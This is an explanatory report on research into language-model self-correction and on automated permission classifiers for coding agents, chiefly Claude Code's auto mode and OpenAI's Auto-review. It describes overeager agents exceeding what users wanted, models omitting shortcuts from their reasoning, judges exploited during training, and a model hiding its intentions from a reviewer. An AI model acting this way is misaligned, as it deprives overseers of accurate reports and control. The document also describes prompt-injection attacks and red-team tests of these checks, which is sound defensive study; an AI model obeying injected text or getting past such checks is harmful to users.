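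Outside feedback can also give the model new information. In a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong eliminates one of the options. A failing software test can give more detail, such as which function misbehaved and on what input. A model that only rereads its reasoning gets no new information, and if it relied on a false rule the first time, it may well rely on it again.

Huang and colleagues object that anyone who has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model for them. This is a fair criticism of the mathematics experiments, but it does not apply to most coding agents, because a compiler can reject a program, or a test can fail, before anyone has written a correct version. This is why the agent that repaired auth.ts could work in a loop even if its model was poor at judging its own code unaided.

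Reflexion's programming result relied only partly on evidence from outside the model. Running a program produces such evidence, but the model also wrote the tests, so a misreading of the problem could affect both the program and the tests. Its retries in ALFWorld also depended on the researchers resetting the game after each failure, which isn't possible with actions such as emailing customers.

### SCoRe: training on second attempts

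The next step was to change the model instead of the prompt. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gave a model two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, whether or not the answer was right, the model was told that there might be an error in its solution and asked to correct it if so.

Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash behaved much like the models Huang and colleagues tested. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

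Kumar and colleagues first trained a model to imitate examples in which a correct answer followed a wrong one. The best version improved by only 1.8 points between attempts. One problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes. Training led the model to make different mistakes, and its skill at correcting the old ones did not carry over. The model also learned to make few changes or none.

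Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too. A model can get full marks on the training tasks by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so it never has to learn to correct mistakes.

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, makes this shortcut less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model:

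$$\text{Stage I:}\quad r(y_2)-\beta_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{first attempts}\,\|\,\text{original model's first attempts})$$

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two attempts, and *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *D* term measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from the original ones, and β₂ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the first attempts still contain the same mistakes, the model can increase its reward only by making useful changes in the second.

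The second stage trains both attempts together and adds a bonus for progress:

$$\text{Stage II:}\quad r(y_1)+r(y_2)+\alpha\,[\,r(y_2)-r(y_1)\,]$$

A milder penalty, omitted here, limits how far both attempts drift. The table shows the rewards with α set to 2 for illustration.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
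| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With the bonus, a model scores lower for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for getting both attempts wrong. The bonus also means that a model could score higher by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. The results show no sign of this, since accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%.

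The trained model reached 64.4% on the second attempt. Checking its answers raised its accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. The 15.6-point improvement in the paper's summary is the difference between those two changes, not a rise in accuracy. Nearly all of it came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, and the trained model still failed to correct about 85% of the answers it got wrong at first.

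The method did better on programs. On HumanEval, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained this way improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, and repaired about a third of its faulty programs without seeing any test results. Both stages contributed to the gain between attempts on MATH, which halved to 2.2 points without the first stage and fell to 2.6 without the bonus.

SCoRe still needed outside feedback during training, when software compared every answer with the correct one or ran the program against tests. The trained model could then check its work without that help, but Kumar and colleagues could train it only on problems that software can mark. They also trained it for a single round of correction, so later rounds may add less.

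### Checking that nobody asked for

A few months after SCoRe, which rewards correction explicitly, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model could develop the habit of correcting itself without such a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a model called R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions from people. A fixed rule checked the final answer to each mathematics problem, and a compiler ran programs against tests. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from the result in the required format, but no reward depended on how it reasoned.

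For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method compared each answer's reward *r* with those of the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely, including any passage in which the model went back over a step. If answers with such passages are correct more often, the model will write more of them, even though nobody scores the passages separately.

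R1-Zero apparently learned to correct its own mistakes during training. Its answers grew longer throughout and included more verification and more alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one example, it breaks off partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the beginning. Over the full training run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

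That rise reflects everything the model learned, so it doesn't measure how much self-correction contributed. Training also may not have created the habit of self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) points to instances of self-reflection at epoch 0, the start of training. The original model may already have picked up some tendency to reconsider from human writing, which reinforcement learning then made more common and more useful.

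Unlike in Self-Refine, the model corrects itself while it is still working on its answer, without a prompt telling it to look again. But the method depends on rewards that are hard to cheat. DeepSeek did not use another model as the judge for reasoning tasks, because it had found that such judges' weaknesses get exploited during large-scale training. For tasks with no fixed answer, it did use model judges to train the finished model, R1, but only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer use risked the same problem.

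### How earlier errors affect later steps

The formula at the start of this section assumes that an error in one step has no effect on the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge could hardly matter. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

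Mistakes also became more frequent as the runs went on. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so the increase was not just earlier errors carrying over. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when they planted errors in the record, and the more errors they planted, the further it fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

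Larger models were better at long tasks but no better at handling errors. Some models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this weakness. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct result instead of continuing a pattern. They also did not see their thinking from earlier turns, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh.

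Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. Among models that used thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one lasting error in 10,000 steps.

Telling models to check the total at each turn gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks eventually used up the space they needed for the task. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing one model only its most recent turns worked better, because it could no longer see most of its old errors. This is safe when the task depends only on the latest total, but a coding agent that loses its early turns may also lose the user's instructions.

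The same pattern may occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step in such tasks was wrong. But they suggest why, when an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, a person may do better to start a new session than to keep correcting it in the old one.

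### Errors that a model catches only in other people's work

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same mistake, in the simplest case a claim that one plus one is three, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If the model corrects the mistake only when it appears in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

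Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and found that their success rate was on average 64.5% lower when an error was in their own answer than when the same error came from a user. Tsui calls this drop the "blind spot". At that average, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake would reach it only 28% of the time after the same mistake in its own answer.

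Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on its own errors rose from 57% to 90%, close to that of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The models were therefore able to correct themselves but rarely did so unprompted. Tsui traces this to their training examples, which mostly show polished answers and almost never show someone noticing a mistake and going back to correct it. When he trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples with many such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many corrections, had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on a user's.

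These figures come from errors that Tsui planted. He also showed models mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, presenting them as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result bears on the popular remedy of having a second copy of a model review the first one's work. The second copy treats the work as someone else's, so it should avoid the blind spot, but if it has the same gaps in its knowledge, it will miss most of the mistakes that come from them. Tsui's range is a lower limit on what the models had the knowledge to catch, and a reviewer that can run the code may find much more.

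### What still holds for newer models

The 2023 results are a poor guide to current agents because Huang and colleagues tested models from before reasoning training became common. Tsui found that the blind spot largely disappeared in the reasoning models he tested, and Sinha and colleagues found the same for self-conditioning. METR's researchers attribute part of the growth in time horizons to better recovery from mistakes.

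Longer tasks can still make models less accurate. In November 2026, Zhao reported four experiments on two open reasoning models from different families, using a task in which software could check every step. In all four, the models got fewer of the same opening steps right when asked for twice as many steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer task's prompt, though for one of the models these lists added only 144 tokens, or fragments of words. So a step can become harder because it belongs to a longer task, and a success rate measured on short tasks will overstate how well an agent does on long ones.

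None of these experiments included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do better. But such models still miss errors that no outside signal reveals, as GPT-6 Astra missed its faulty setting in Epoch AI's test.

### Which human checkpoints self-correction can replace

Self-correction can take over most of the work of the programmer who pasted one error message after another into the chatbot. If an outside signal quickly reveals a mistake and the agent can undo it, a person adds little by approving each attempt. Many interruptions during a run are also unnecessary now, because the agent can read the error and try something else instead of stopping for help.

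Self-correction can replace part of the human decision to accept a result, depending on how much of the job an automatic check covers. A proof checker covers almost everything that matters about a proof once people agree on the statement to be proved, while a test suite leaves some behavior untested. Without such a check, a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct. A model may also find a fault and not report it, since some models take shortcuts that they leave out of their written reasoning.

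Approval before an irreversible action is harder to hand over to a model, because noticing a mistaken payment afterwards doesn't bring the money back. A model can check the payment beforehand, but for a large sum a company would need a very low rate of undetected errors, and the experiments above give no reason to assume that models achieve this.

Self-correction helps least with setting the goal. All these experiments gave the model a well-defined problem, and Sinha and colleagues even supplied the plan, so none of them tested what happens when a model misunderstands what someone wants. An agent that misreads one request in ten will still fail about one time in ten, even if it repairs every later error, unless something in the work reveals the misunderstanding.

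For example, the programmer might ask an agent to remove inactive accounts from her website. She means accounts whose owners never confirmed their email address, but the agent takes "inactive" to mean that nobody has logged in for 90 days. It writes code and tests based on that definition, fixes two bugs and runs the tests until they pass. Each fix makes the code more reliable at deleting the wrong accounts. A second model that reads only the agent's description of the task will also approve the work. The programmer could have caught the mistake by reading one line of the agent's plan before it wrote any code.

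## From approving every command to an automatic check: Claude Code in 2026

The permission prompt that an agent shows before it acts, like a line in a plan, can prevent a mistake only if somebody reads it. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how Claude Code's users treat these prompts, and then handed most of the decisions to a second model.

### How people supervised the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. In the API data, they could study only single tool calls, and they sampled 998,481 of them. Claude sorted the data into categories because privacy limits kept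 the researchers from reading the conversations.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects two causes for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

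The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already work more independently than users let them, which it calls a deployment overhang. It also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable because METR measures task difficulty, not running time. Data from Anthropic's own staff provides better support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

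Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when needed, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. If a turn wasn't interrupted, the user may have been satisfied or may have been away, since the agent carries on unless someone presses Escape.

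Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Asking about a vague request is one of the few ways to catch a misunderstood goal. The agent that deleted the wrong accounts would have done no harm if it had asked what "inactive" meant.

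In the wider API data, a person seemed to be involved in 73% of tool calls. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. The measured share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible.

### Approval fatigue

People who must approve one routine request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

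A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and somebody who studied every one might also approve 97%. The gap between plans and permission prompts also needs careful interpretation. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user chooses to keep planning and says what should change, so many of these rejections are probably edits. But that is a reason to value the plan as a checkpoint. It describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, when changing course takes little effort. A permission prompt often shows a single shell command, and the user has to work out its purpose and what it will affect.

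The settings files are stronger evidence that people wanted to get rid of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Those rules are nearly as permissive, because an agent that can run any Python program can write one to do almost anything a shell command could. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off almost all prompts and checks.

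So in mid-2026 the alternative to an automatic check was seldom a person reading each command. It was usually somebody clicking quickly, or nobody.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode replaces the person answering approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. The four dangers Anthropic had in mind include an overeager agent, which goes further than the user wanted to get the job done; an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy; and an agent pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

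The fourth danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result to divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. A chatbot that follows such instructions can give a bad answer, but an agent can also leak a password or delete files. Permission prompts were supposed to guard against this as well, but they work only if the user notices that a command has nothing to do with the request.

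Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of November 2026, describes a fixed order in which Claude Code handles each action.

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for the command that runs the tests, lets the action through. Claude Code sets aside the broad allow rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
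2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. There are exceptions for protected files, which include Git's records and Claude Code's own settings, and the first time the agent reads something outside the folder, the user gets a prompt.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, network requests and the launching of subagents.

Repairing auth.ts would have produced three prompts in manual mode but should produce none in auto mode. The edit falls under the second step, and the two test runs either match an allow rule or go to the classifier, which should approve them.

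### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed the tool output because injected instructions arrive through it. A separate probe scans the output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

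If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed, because it doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool output. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When it tried including both, the classifier got worse at spotting overeager actions. It also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

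The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision on each action it receives, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so they avoid the delay of the second.

The agent could also avoid scrutiny by delegating, because a subagent receives the main agent's orders as if they were a user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, applies the same rules to each of the subagent's actions, and reviews the work at the end. The final review can only attach a warning to the result.

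### What counts as permission, and what no request can unlock

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the classifier's prohibitions into two groups. One group, soft denials, covers destructive actions such as force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of a project). The user can allow such an action by naming it exactly. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Each approval normally covers only one action.

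Hard denials apply no matter what the user has asked for. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination. Anyone who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials. They can also write deny rules that apply before the classifier runs. Anthropic recommends these rules for anything that must never happen, because they don't depend on a model's judgment.

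A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier treats this as a reason to block, even if Claude thinks the condition has been met. But the limit, like any other instruction in the conversation, can be lost when the harness summarises a long session.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude keeps working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path, not a way around the block. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier fails to reach a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

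When a script runs Claude Code unattended, there is no one to ask for approval. In March, such a run ended when it reached the limit. By November, the harness blocked the action and let the agent continue. This suits long unattended jobs, where one disputed command shouldn't waste a night's work, but it also means that repeated attempts at forbidden actions no longer end the run.

In September, the classifier decided whether to allow deletions of critical folders, such as a user's whole home directory, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Under the November documentation, the user decides again. A prompt appears in the terminal with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. The job can therefore continue while the user is away.

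### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. One contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. Another contained 52 real overeager actions by Claude that employees had either refused at the time or flagged later. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
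|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous calls. Without it, the agent would be needlessly blocked about once in every twelve calls.

Even with both stages, most blocks are probably false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare. Among 10,000 harmless calls, the classifier would block 40. If another ten calls were dangerous, which is a generous guess, it would block about eight of them. Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, found a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, and it may be, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

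The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. It treated "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering later actions too. Rewording its instructions didn't solve this without making something else worse.

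In March, Anthropic said that someone who ran Claude Code with all prompts off would gain a great deal from auto mode. For someone who read each request carefully, it said, auto mode was "arguably a regression". It also called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". By August, the company was instead comparing auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, and it argued that its classifier was safer.

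By then the classifier had also changed. It had more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public and whether a command would throw away unsaved work, and it had explicit rules on where secrets and confidential data may go. The list of blocked actions kept growing into the autumn, but some permissions widened. In March the classifier blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch, and by November it allowed them by default.

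### People against the classifier

For the August comparison, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. Anthropic's published totals are enough to calculate the full comparison.

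| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

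The decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue, and it is the best published evidence of it. But fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have had no reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and there was no company database to lose. A developer working on her own production system would have more at stake and know better which commands look odd there. She could well do better than 13.6%, though nobody knows by how much. The study provides evidence about people who click through prompts, but little about careful reviewers.

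Keeping the human prompt as a second safeguard after the classifier would add almost nothing, unless people pay more attention when prompts are rare, which is possible. In the table, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

An 89% catch rate still lets through one dangerous command in nine. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, raised this objection the day after Anthropic published, though he agreed that the classifier is better than asking people to approve commands all day. The number that get through also depends on how often an agent tries something dangerous. At the rates in the study, an agent in auto mode would have to make almost eight times as many dangerous attempts as a supervised one for the same number to get through. Some increase in attempts is likely, because auto mode lets agents do more. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running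 auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous commands would let fewer through than the classifier for the same number of attempts.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponded to harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

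These were real projects with real stakes, which answers the main complaint about the paid testers. But nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. In May and June users had to opt in to auto mode, and those who did may have been more skilled, or may have switched to manual approval for delicate work. If they switched, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two checks were equally good. Many users in manual mode also had the broad allow rules described above, so some harmful commands may have run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, which alone could explain part of the difference.

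The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions out of equal totals, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, making auto mode slightly more dangerous. If they flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic didn't give the number of flagged sessions for either mode, so outsiders can't work out which is the case. A trial that randomly assigned willing users to a mode would settle most of this.

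### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic commissioned two outside red-teaming tests of auto mode, which are deliberate searches for failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

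The improvement carried over to unseen attacks, so it can't come only from patching the known examples. Apollo Research chose the attacks in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) to find weak points, and real sessions contain few such attacks, so the 7% doesn't estimate failures in daily use. The paper is more useful for showing what remains unsolved. A classifier that blocks a risky change when the agent writes it will stop much harmless work, while one that waits until the change takes effect has fewer chances to act. It is also unclear what it means for a user to authorise an action in a task that runs for days, and the same difficulty caused most of the misses in March.

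In July, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks that would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as fraud or data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The zero is due mostly to the models rather than to auto mode. With auto mode off and no other safeguard in place, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and would presumably do better if they tuned them against the current models and the classifier. Finally, ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios, so the test is closer to a sample of 72 than of 720. Zero failures in 72 independent cases would still be compatible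 with a failure rate of about 4%.

Willison considers prompt injection more worrying than accidental damage. He said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved it, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later in August, an outside researcher reported getting past the automatic check. Willison (2026) concluded that an agent that might attract an attacker is safe only in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys.

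An attacker can keep trying until the classifier lets a harmful action through. A sandbox that doesn't contain the customer database prevents the loss of that database, however often the classifier errs. A sandbox takes more work, though. Anthropic points out that each new thing an agent needs to do requires more configuration, and that network access weakens the isolation. The two work well together, and Anthropic supports using both.

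### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI reached a similar design from a different starting point. Codex already confined its agent to a sandbox and asked the user whenever the agent needed to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends those requests to a separate agent instead. In the paper's illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the original agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. In manual mode it would have stopped 720 times, which is the basis for OpenAI's figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

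Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it gets, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything and still be paying attention, so the case against human approval has to rest on tests with planted dangers. On OpenAI's artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds.

The two companies made opposite choices about what the check may read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer sees tool output and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, so it could find out whose job abc123 is. This access also means that hostile text can reach the reviewer.

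In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with full access. The measured reduction was larger than for auto mode because GPT-5.6 Sol left more attacks for the safeguards to stop, although the sandbox may account for part of it. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

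Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and report that their own testers misled it into approving commands. It also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. Auto mode has a similar gap because it lets the agent edit most project files without review.

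### The defaults in late 2026

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a preview that users of Anthropic's Team plan had to switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, still start in manual mode. In a scripted run, manual mode makes Claude Code refuse any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it beforehand.

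People who had chosen another mode kept it, though many got a one-time offer to switch. The new default therefore applied mostly to people who had left the prompts on. Auto mode most helps people who had turned off every check, but they get it only if they accept the offer or change their settings.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Some of its customers make similar exceptions while using auto mode for other work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live cloud systems and verifies each tool call by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all the code he writes, and once left an agent running from ten at night until five in the morning. He returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code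 on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

The user still sets the goal, and can ask for a plan and reject it. The user also decides which outside systems the classifier should trust and which actions should always require approval, and reviews the result. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

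People now have to make some effort to keep two of these decisions. Auto mode encourages Claude to carry on without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. Anthropic described such stops in February as an important kind of oversight, and they are the stops most likely to reveal a misunderstood goal. The agent may also now push to the main branch, so its changes can enter the main version of the code before anybody has read them. A team that wants a person to read the changes first has to protect the branch or add an ask rule for pushes.

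## Rewriting large programs with one supervising engineer

Requiring a person to read every change works only while the changes are small enough to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes merging a change of more than a million added lines, which agents had produced in 11 days. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would have taken a full working year.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements. So in May 2026 he tried the translation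 with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so he was testing his employer's product.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner made the two main design decisions himself. The agents would translate everything at once, and they would copy the old program's structure instead of improving it. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents produced a second file listing how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both files, and Sumner read them too. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

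The work ran through about 50 workflows, loops that hand out tasks to many agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code, which had compiled without errors, released memory that another library was still using. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the project.

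The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and Sumner writes that at first "absolutely none of it worked". The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness saved to a file and divided among the agents. Once the code compiled, the agents got the program to start, then got its individual commands to run, and then turned to the tests.

### What happened when something failed

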